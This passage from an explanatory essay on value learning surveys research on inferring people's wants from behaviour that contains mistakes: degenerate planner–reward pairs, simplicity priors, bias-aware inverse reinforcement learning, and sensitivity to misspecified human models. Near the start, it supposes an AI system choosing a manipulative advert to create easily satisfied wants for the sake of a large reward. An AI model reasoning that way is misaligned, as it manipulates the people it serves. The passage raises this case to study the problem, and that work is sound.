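The top row is an ordinary account of someone with a weakness for chocolate. Mindermann and Armstrong call the next three pairs degenerate. With the indifferent planner, she follows a script and wants nothing. With the greedy planner, she never makes a mistake, because her reward function lists what she does. With the anti-greedy planner, everything she does is a mistake. The bottom row reverses both the planner and the reward function from the ordinary account, so the two reversals cancel out.

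All five pairs predict the same behaviour from her in every situation, so no observation of what she does can favour one pair over another. But they imply different instructions for the assistant, and those implied by the top and bottom rows are opposite.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that manipulation raises the same difficulty. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert may be rational throughout and want the product once she has seen the advert, or she may never have wanted it and the advert overrode her judgement. Her behaviour fits both accounts. A system that thinks the first account very unlikely might still act on it if it can choose an advert that creates wants that are extremely easy to satisfy, because the small chance of a large reward then outweighs the likely harm.

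### Does simplicity settle it?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To most people, a shopper with a weakness for chocolate is a simpler idea than one who pursues the opposite of what she wants. Mindermann and Armstrong test this intuition with a standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

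Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns a program that produces a compatible pair into a program for the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations available. The indifferent pair needs the program for the policy, a line that returns that policy whatever the reward, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs the same program, a line that awards 1 point for doing what the policy does, and a search for the highest score. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour were a billion bits long, these additions would barely change its length. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so any account of what a person wants has an opposite that is about as simple.

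The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one in which such operations are short. Someone could rig a language so that the single symbol 0 stood for the true pair. Other ways of measuring simplicity don't solve the problem either. The result still holds if the measure counts the program's running time as well as its length. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is as simple as possible, and limiting only the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

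Favouring simple accounts would lead a system astray only if the reasonable account is more complex than the others. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that it is, but offer this as a conjecture. A reasonable account must include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account must also include a judgement about which behaviour is biased. People disagree about this, and it cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and in another study some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

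*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the point as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures information, R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy. The reward function and planner together contain more information than the policy, so the rest has to come from another source. The paper also assumes that anyone who knew the planner and the policy could deduce the reward function. That seems too strong, because a flawless planner's choices reveal the ranking of outcomes but not how much better one is than another, and an indifferent planner's choices reveal nothing about the reward.

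This second half of the argument has a gap. The true account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce her behaviour. If her wants and biases caused the behaviour, the shortest program for it might well contain them. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program and add something to it, so each would be slightly longer than the true account. The inequality does not rule this out, because any explanation of how something came about, even the shortest, contains more information than the thing alone.

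The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by splitting it into laws and starting conditions. That split also has degenerate versions, such as one that puts the whole history into the starting conditions and has laws that do nothing, but few people would conclude that physicists are wrong to look for simple laws.

But physicists can test their laws by running new experiments, and a theory that predicts every result correctly gives them most of what they need. An assistant that knows the shopper's full policy can already predict everything the shopper will do. It still needs to separate the shopper's wants from the shopper's mistakes, and testing predictions cannot help, because every pair of wants and mistakes that fits the policy predicts the same behaviour.

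The reverse of the true pair also remains possible. If the true pair is the simplest, its reverse might be ten bits longer. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so it would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. But the ten-bit difference depends on the choice of programming language, not on evidence about the shopper, and a different language could just as easily favour the reverse.

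A brain may not have separate parts for wanting and planning. The shortest program for a person's behaviour would then have many interacting parts, and somebody would have to decide which of them the assistant should serve and which it should correct. So although the objection shows that nobody has proved that simplicity fails, it gives little reason to expect that the shortest program would show which of its parts were the person's wants.

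### Doing better than the person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people need the inference for. He imagines a system that has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real systems have far less to work with, but he considers it far from solved.

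With such a table, a system could imitate the person perfectly, which is enough for many purposes. But people also want AI systems to make better decisions than they do, and a perfect imitation of a tired radiologist misses the same tumours she does. To improve on her, the system needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can work out which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. This is why, for Christiano, the error model "isn't an afterthought".

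Ordinary machine learning does not produce such a model. Developers judge a model by how accurately it predicts, and a perfectly accurate model of the radiologist predicts her errors and her good diagnoses equally well. Christiano also doubts that brain science will provide the answer. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which is not what people have in mind when they ask for help. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

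He allows that people can act almost rationally in narrow tasks, where a simple model of their errors is about right. Such a model may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but he thinks it probably won't work for designing a city or running a company.

### The assumptions people bring

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. If a friend orders fruit, eats chocolate instead and then groans, most onlookers will think that she gave in to temptation, not that she was trying to make herself unhappy. The theorem applies to onlookers too, so they must be using premises they didn't get from watching behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The theorem doesn't rule out that a few simple assumptions could be enough, with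 data supplying the rest, and Mindermann and Armstrong hope that this is the case.

Even weak assumptions rule out many explanations of the shopper's choices. If people don't systematically aim for what they like least, she is not anti-greedy, and she does not pick the worse snack in advance. If people generally care about something, she is not indifferent. She might still want fruit and give in to chocolate, or want exactly what she takes each time. Choosing between these explanations requires a more debatable assumption, such as that decisions made in advance count for more than decisions made on the spot.

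We could also ask her what she wants. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* points out that direct, reliable declarations of preference can separate worlds that passive records cannot. But the declarations have to be reliable, and saying "I wish I'd had the fruit" is also something she does, so the full policy already includes it. She might say it because it is true, or because people expect a little guilt about chocolate. To take it as evidence, a listener has to assume something about how her wants affect what she says.

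The same problem arises when we look inside the person. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he must have the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead to the same call.

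If Alice were a computer program, her code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50 per cent, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50 per cent. But the code helps only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents that chance, and a human Alice's neurons don't have labels. Most people would instead watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards. That would probably work, given what they already assume about how people pursue money or love.

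### Acting when several rewards remain possible

A system may have to act before it has enough information to pick out one reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that still fit the evidence the feasible set. They note that most existing methods, including popular ones for RLHF, pick an arbitrary member of this set and act as if it were the truth. Their alternative is to choose the action whose worst-case loss is smallest:

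best action = arg min over x of [ max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x) ]

Here L(r, x) is the loss from doing x if r is the person's true reward function.

Suppose two reward functions remain possible for the shopper. In one, chocolate is worth 10 and fruit 0; in the other, the values are swapped. A sandwich is worth 7 in both. An assistant that guesses between them could lose 10 points compared with sending the best snack, while one that sends the sandwich loses 3 whichever reward function is right. The assistant might also need less information than it seems to, because different reward functions can have the same best snack.

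The smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the evidence is for the task. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that if this loss is too large, the developers need more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. Without the sandwich, for instance, the assistant could do no better than toss a coin, with an expected loss of 5 points. The method also needs behaviour to rule out some reward functions, which requires an assumption about the planner, such as that the person is optimal, noisily rational or always within a certain amount of the best. With no such assumption, every reward function is feasible and the half-maximal bound applies again.

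No real observer has the full policy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer who has seen an AI agent in one environment can predict what it will do in another. They make the problem easy in other ways. The observer sees the rewards as well as the actions, the agent always does what it believes is best, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the observed environment.

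Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by the patient's blood pressure. The system then meets patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both fit everything the observer has seen but would lead the system to choose different treatments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the observer can narrow the system's preference for one treatment over the other only to between −0.4 and 0.8, so neither choice can be ruled out. Predictions tend to be better when the new condition was already common in the old environment. In favourable cases the observer can exclude some actions, or all but one.

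These limits arise because the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs, even if it knows what the agent wants. Someone observing people usually knows neither, and people often have false beliefs about familiar situations and fail to do what they think is best. For example, an assistant that has watched someone only at home should be less sure of what she will do on holiday than these bounds suggest, even before it tries to work out which of her holiday choices are mistakes.

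## Building known biases into the inference

Behaviour alone cannot show which of a person's choices were mistakes, but psychologists know a good deal about the mistakes people tend to make. A designer can build that knowledge into the system's model of the person, and the system can then infer the person's wants and biases together. Someone still has to assume which behaviour counts as biased, but doing so is often better than assuming that every error is random.

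In the grocery assistant example, the shopper values chocolate at 2 and fruit at 1 under H1, the values are reversed under H2, and β is 1. Five chocolate choices raised the probability of H1 to 0.993. Suppose instead that the snacks were in front of her each time, and that immediacy adds 2 to chocolate's value at the moment of choice. (A fixed bonus is a simpler stand-in for the present-bias formula.) She then picks chocolate with probability 0.95 under H1 (4 against 1 for fruit) and 0.73 under H2 (3 against 2). Each chocolate choice therefore multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by only 1.30, and five of them raise its probability to 0.79.

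When she orders in advance, the bonus doesn't apply. Fruit then has a probability of 0.27 under H1 and 0.73 under H2, so each advance order of fruit cuts the odds of H1 over H2 to about a third of what they were.

| What the shopper has chosen | H1 if all errors are random | H1 if immediacy adds 2 to chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate five times on the spot | 0.993 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus fruit once in advance | 0.98 | 0.58 |
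| The same, plus fruit twice in advance | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Both columns use the same seven choices, made in the same circumstances. The random-error model cannot represent the fact that she made two of them in advance, so it only counts five choices against two. Seeing her choose in different circumstances is informative only if the model includes how circumstances affect choices.

The assistant can learn whether she has the bias from the same choices it uses to infer what she wants. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for four combinations: H1 or H2, each with a bonus of 0 or 2. After all seven choices, it gives a probability of 0.91 to her having the bias and 0.39 to H1.

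*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the same idea for robots that learn from demonstrations. People first demonstrate a task without guidance and may neglect some of its features. They are then told which neglected features to attend to, and give more demonstrations. The method assumes one reward function for both sets of demonstrations but gives each set its own rationality parameters. Neglecting a feature in the unguided set is then only weak evidence that the person doesn't care about it.

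### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a fuller model, for people who may have false beliefs as well as give in to temptation. They keep the noisy-rationality formula but replace the reward in it with a value that shrinks with delay:

value of an action = U / (1 + kd) + expected value of what follows

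Here U is what the action itself yields, d is how many steps away the action is, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. The value of what follows comes from the same formula, with d increased by one. This is called hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, a reward four steps away counts for a fifth of its full worth and a reward one step away counts for half, so the person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the nearer one approaches.

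To evaluate a step, a person also has to predict what she will do after it. A naive planner expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. A sophisticated planner knows that her later self will discount rewards by their delay measured from that later time, and plans around this.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diner walking through a small grid of streets. In a simplified version without noise, suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 18, with k = 1. The doughnut shop is four steps away. The café is six steps away by a street that passes the shop, or seven by a street that avoids it.

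At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the café, by the short street, is worth 18/7 = 2.57, so a naive diner sets off for the café. Three steps later, the doughnut shop is one step away and the café is three. The doughnut is now worth 10/2 = 5 and the café 18/4 = 4.5, so she goes in for a doughnut. A sophisticated diner foresees this switch. She expects the short street to lead to a doughnut, worth 2, and the long one to lead to the café, worth 18/8 = 2.25, so she takes the long one.

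An observer can work backwards from her detour to her preferences. The café must be worth more than 16 to her, or she would have gone straight for the doughnut. It must also be worth less than 20, or she would have trusted herself to walk past the shop. From one walk, the observer learns what she wants, roughly how much she wants it, and that she knows her own weakness. A model with only random errors would treat the extra step as a random mistake.

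The map in the original example has a second doughnut shop, slightly nearer the start. This makes the naive diner's walk informative too, because someone who just wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer shop.

There is also a noodle shop. If it is closed and the diner may not know that, she may instead have taken the detour to get noodles. Evans and colleagues represent her beliefs as probabilities, which she updates as she sees more. Their program then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner, given the route she walked. When several explanations fit, it keeps all of them.

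They then compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw two episodes in which the diner showed a liking for the café, followed by either the naive or the sophisticated walk. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one.

Another experiment left out the earlier episodes and didn't say whether the diner's beliefs were accurate. Thirty-one people wrote explanations of the naive walk and 40 of the sophisticated one. Few explanations fell outside the categories the program could represent, and the top three for each walk were the same for people and program. This time both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. As the café example shows, temptation explains the walk only if the café's value lies in a narrow range,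 which is why the program ranked it lower.

In the last experiment, the diner went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the detour. Counting visits suggests that she prefers doughnuts, as does a model without time inconsistency. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. That is too close to half to show that most people would draw this conclusion, but it suggests that many of them don't just count visits.

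All three experiments test whether the program's inferences resemble an onlooker's, and onlookers can be wrong about what a person wants. Evans and colleagues recognise this and list finding another standard to test against as a priority.

### People who plan a little, act and replan

A person can also fail to get what she wants because she didn't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze game in which a player wants one of three coloured gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem might use her first key on the nearest door and then find that she needed two other keys before opening it. She can no longer reach the gem, but an observer should still conclude that she wanted it.

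In their model, the player considers a limited and random number of possible situations, picks a promising one and heads for it. She thinks again only when that partial plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Most of the randomness is in her planning, not in how she follows the plan. Under noisy rationality, by contrast, she knows the value of every move but makes random errors as she plays.

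The observer's program keeps several guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the player moves, it extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted her moves, and can replace those that predicted poorly. This takes much less computation than solving the whole game for every possible goal. In the maze, it averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a standard noisy-rational method.

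Eight people watched ten games, six of which involved poor or failed plans, and judged the player's goal as each game went on. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs. The noisy-rational method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51, even though it was given the players' moves in advance. In one game the player picked up a key that suggested she wanted the yellow gem, then turned back for another key. People and the program switched their guess to the blue gem. The noisy-rational method still favored yellow, because it assumes players are fairly likely to undo an earlier move by mistake.

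Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on games played by five people, whose way of planning was unknown. Three quarters of the way through a game, it ranked the right goal first in 79 per cent of maze games and 73 per cent of games in which players stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. This was a small pilot study, with eight observers and five players, and the program only had to choose among three gems or five words, whereas a program inferring what a shopper wants would have no such short list.

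In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried limited planning on more people and let how far ahead they plan vary from moment to moment. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but look different numbers of steps ahead, then estimates which mixture of them fits each situation. It correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of pedestrians' actions and 71.8 per cent of drivers' actions, against 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method with unlimited foresight.

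The inferred wants changed much less than the predictions. The new method's reward functions correlated 0.75 with the standard method's for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Reward functions from repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. A model that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted better than either method, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan, and it is hard to tell whether the method also inferred what they wanted more accurately.

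Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence that the planning depths were real. More anxious pedestrians varied their planning depth less, but this link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their game scores.

### Learning the planner from data

The methods of Evans and Zhi-Xuan require a designer to specify the bias in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a system could instead learn a person's whole way of planning from data. Some assumptions are unavoidable, so they tried two sets. In both, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then added either that the system knows what the person wanted in some of those tasks, or only that the person is close to rational.

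The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The known-rewards method trains the network on tasks with known rewards. It then holds the network fixed and, in each new task, adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the person did. The near-rational method first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

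The "people" were simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. They moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven squares in each grid. There were six kinds of simulated people: an optimal planner, a naive one, a sophisticated one, a short-sighted one, and two that were either too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work as intended. The researchers simulated each kind with and without random errors. They scored each method by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred reward function.

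| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, assuming near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning the planner beat assuming one, but every method in the table used the same kind of network, which was a mediocre planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 86.9 per cent for the known-rewards method and 88.5 per cent for the method that assumed near-rationality. The exact planner modelled no biases, but it also did better on every biased demonstrator that made no random errors, with 96.1 per cent for the naive one against 91.1 for the known-rewards method. In these grids, finding the best square is usually enough, and most biased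 demonstrators eventually reach it.

The exact planner did badly on some demonstrators that made random errors, falling to 8.7 per cent for the one that was otherwise optimal. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems need a middle ground between learning from data and using what is already known about human biases.

One of their control tests removed the assumption of near-rationality. They left out the step in which the network imitates a perfect planner and let it learn the planner and rewards together from scratch. This version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new maps better than any other, at 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the usual near-rational method. But it recovered only 2.6 per cent of the reward. Without the assumption, the network found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward function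 was almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrator wanted.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed the imperfect planner. They trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learned to infer what someone wants directly from what they do. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robot task, it inferred rewards for picking up and placing an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on those rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward.

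The method works even when behaviour is consistently wrong, as long as different wants still produce different behaviour. If someone always points to the opposite side of the table from what she wants, the system can easily work out what she wants once it has seen enough examples. But the examples need correct labels, and Schwarzer and colleagues took theirs from a simulator. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, the pick-and-place score fell to 2 per cent. A grocery app has no record of what its customers truly wanted, and someone who labelled their orders would have to decide which ones were mistakes. People must also behave the same way when they use the system as they did in the training examples.

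### Models trained on millions of human choices

In psychology experiments, researchers often do know what people are after, because they set the rewards. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 160 such experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each participant did next, and named the result Centaur.

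Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It gave a typical probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, against about 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.) It also did better than the specialised model when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a task with two options gained a third.

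Centaur is a much broader forward model than any hand-built list of biases. However, it predicts behaviour from context and has no separate representation of what a person wants that an assistant could extract and act on.

Critics have mostly asked whether Centaur behaves like a person at all. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting someone's next choice from producing a realistic series of choices. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts well in a task where people rarely switch, but it never switches when it generates the choices itself. In one such task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted individual choices better than plain Llama, but when it played alone it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all.

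The two groups disagree about another task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more choices left.

Liu and Ding (2025) argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur doesn't understand its instructions. If so, it may be relying on patterns in people's choices rather than on what they were told to do, and would be a poor guide to what someone with a new goal would do. Burr, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thinks the criticism is enough to "shift the burden of proof" but doesn't refute the wider programme, because Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best when given the full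 text.

Even a model that matched people's behaviour perfectly might not work the way people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. The researchers conclude that a good fit isn't evidence of human-like thinking. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without thinking like a human, as long as its behaviour is realistic. That seems right for testing the design of an experiment, but not for correcting people's mistakes.

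Centaur may still help researchers find models that do describe a mechanism. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design experiments, run them on Centaur instead of people, and revise their theories over 25 rounds. The task was to choose between two products, given up to five ratings of differing reliability. In the best resulting theory, people check the ratings in order of reliability and stop if one difference stands out. If none does, they weigh all the ratings.

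The researchers then tested this theory on ten experiments with real people. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two textbook rules. Theories that the same system had developed from those ten experiments had an error of 0.018. Jagadish and colleagues argue that the simulator only has to be accurate in the respects that distinguish the competing theories. They recommend switching to human participants once the theories start to make similar predictions or the experiments differ greatly from what Centaur was trained on.

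## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

The same seven snack choices gave a probability of 0.95 that the shopper preferred chocolate when the model assumed all her errors were random, but only 0.34 when it assumed that having the snack in front of her made chocolate more tempting. Every model of a person contains some error, so designers need to know how much that error affects the inferred wants. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that designers can probably manage if a mostly accurate model leads to mostly accurate inferences about wants, but that the difficulty may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in those inferences.

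### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem for each possibility. The pessimistic theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true wants are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

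In one example, a person who wants either low numbers or high ones picks a number between 0 and 1. An observer sees her pick 1 and concludes that she wants high numbers. But if she wants low numbers, she also has a bias that makes her hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that she rarely picks from it, and the rest of her behaviour matches the observer's model. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to see.

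Their second theorem is more hopeful:

expected squared error in the wants ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones in the situations she actually reaches. The number c is larger when different wants lead to more clearly different choices. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the error in the inferred wants.

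The theorem has two conditions. The first is that one reward function fits the data best, which excludes cases where the data can't identify what a person wants. The second is that choices satisfy strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising the value of something makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Most simple choices seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a small maze that breaks it. In the maze, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

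They also derived limits on the model's error for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what actions lead to. In both cases the error grows at most in proportion to the bias, but the multiplier can be very large. With five possible actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 in the model and 0.97 in the person, the formula limits the error to 500. A model with an error of 500 would give the person's real choices a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the true one, so the limit is too loose to be useful in practice.

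The tests were more encouraging than that figure, because in every test small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing small grids who underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. They also simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some players misjudged how the spacecraft responded to the controls, and others were still learning. The learners matter because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out, earlier methods for handling human error assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed.

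For a test with human data, the researchers recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was, starting with a model of a near-perfect player. As the researchers gradually mixed the imitated human behaviour into that model, the inferred position improved, with no sudden failures.

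However, mixing in the right answer is an easy way to improve a model, and a designer who corrects one bias at a time may not move so directly towards the truth. Each test also had only one unknown number to infer. Describing what somebody wants from a grocery order, let alone from life, would take far more.

### Why theorists disagree

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They argue that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward function, and that Hong and colleagues left open whether people's choices usually respond to their wants in the orderly way the Hong theorem needs.

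Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by subtracting one set of reward numbers from another. Rewards of 0.01 for chocolate and 0 for fruit differ very little from rewards of 0 for chocolate and 0.01 for fruit, but they rank the snacks in opposite orders. Rewards of 2 and 1 differ greatly from 200 and 100, but the ranking is the same. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if two reward functions rank all possible policies identically.

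By this measure, a tiny change in behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred wants under noisy rationality or any other model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward. A shopper with β = 1 who values chocolate 0.01 more than fruit picks chocolate 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who is wrong about a shopper's behaviour by half a percentage point can get her preference backwards. This error matters little, because she barely cares which snack she gets, but the measure does not account for how strong a preference is and counts the error as a complete reversal.

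Their result on discounting is harder to dismiss. They prove that the inferred reward function can be badly wrong if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's. Suppose a gym course takes 90 points of effort this month and brings 100 points of benefit next month. If someone's discount factor is 0.9, the benefit is worth 90 points to her now, so she doesn't mind whether she goes. An observer who assumes 0.91 values the benefit at 91, and has to explain her indifference by supposing that she dislikes the course by 1 point. If the amounts were 9,000 and 10,000, that imaginary dislike would be 100 points, perhaps more than anything else in her life. A small mistake about what her actions lead to can cause the same kind of error.

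The two groups' theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of possible wants. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, and a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. Hong and colleagues require a single best fit within a limited set of reward functions, which excludes most cases where huge gains and losses cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, and suggest that allowing only simple reward functions might help, provided that the true one is still included. But people do make large sacrifices that later benefits nearly cancel, such as studying for a degree, and an observer's estimate of a student's discount factor will never be exactly right.

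### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

In practice, the model of the human is often very wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of such errors with simulated people. With real people, they would have needed to know what each person truly wanted, which they could have found out only by making assumptions about that person's biases.

They simulated random noise and seven systematic biases:

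- believing that one has more control over chance events than one does
- optimism or pessimism
- distorted weighing of gains and losses
- caring about the best moment of an experience more than its total
- discounting the future too steeply
- ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps
- hyperbolic discounting

When the observer assumed noisy rationality, it sometimes inferred what biased people wanted less accurately than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. The observer assumes that she weighed both and concludes that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other, which leaves its estimate further from the truth than before it watched her. This is consistent with the theorem of Hong and colleagues, which limits the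 inference error only when the error in the model of the human is small.

An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, where people's errors are random. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was also better than assuming random errors. This was true when the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps and the observer assumed that she discounted the future steeply, and also when the two were swapped.

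The grocery example shows how much the assumed strength of the bias can matter. The true bonus for having chocolate in front of her was 2. If the assistant assumes a bonus of 1, the seven choices give a probability of 0.70 that she prefers chocolate. That is an improvement on 0.95, but the assistant still picks the wrong snack. If it assumes a bonus of 3, the probability is 0.19, and it picks the right snack but is too confident.

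A biased person can also reveal more than a rational one, if the observer has the right model of her. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who needed to merge into traffic and had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess among four. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. The observer's typical probability for the truth then rose to 50 per cent. (These percentages are geometric means, calculated from the reported log losses.)

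In small random environments with enough data, every tested departure from rationality, including random noise, was more informative at some strength about what the human wanted than perfect rationality was. The only exception was the distorted weighing of gains and losses.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but they had not tested this on anyone, and it would be safer in a simulator than on a motorway. Benefiting from a bias also requires a precise model of it, which designers rarely have. For now, the harm from ignoring biases seems more relevant to real systems than the possible gain from exploiting them.

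### Options the person never saw

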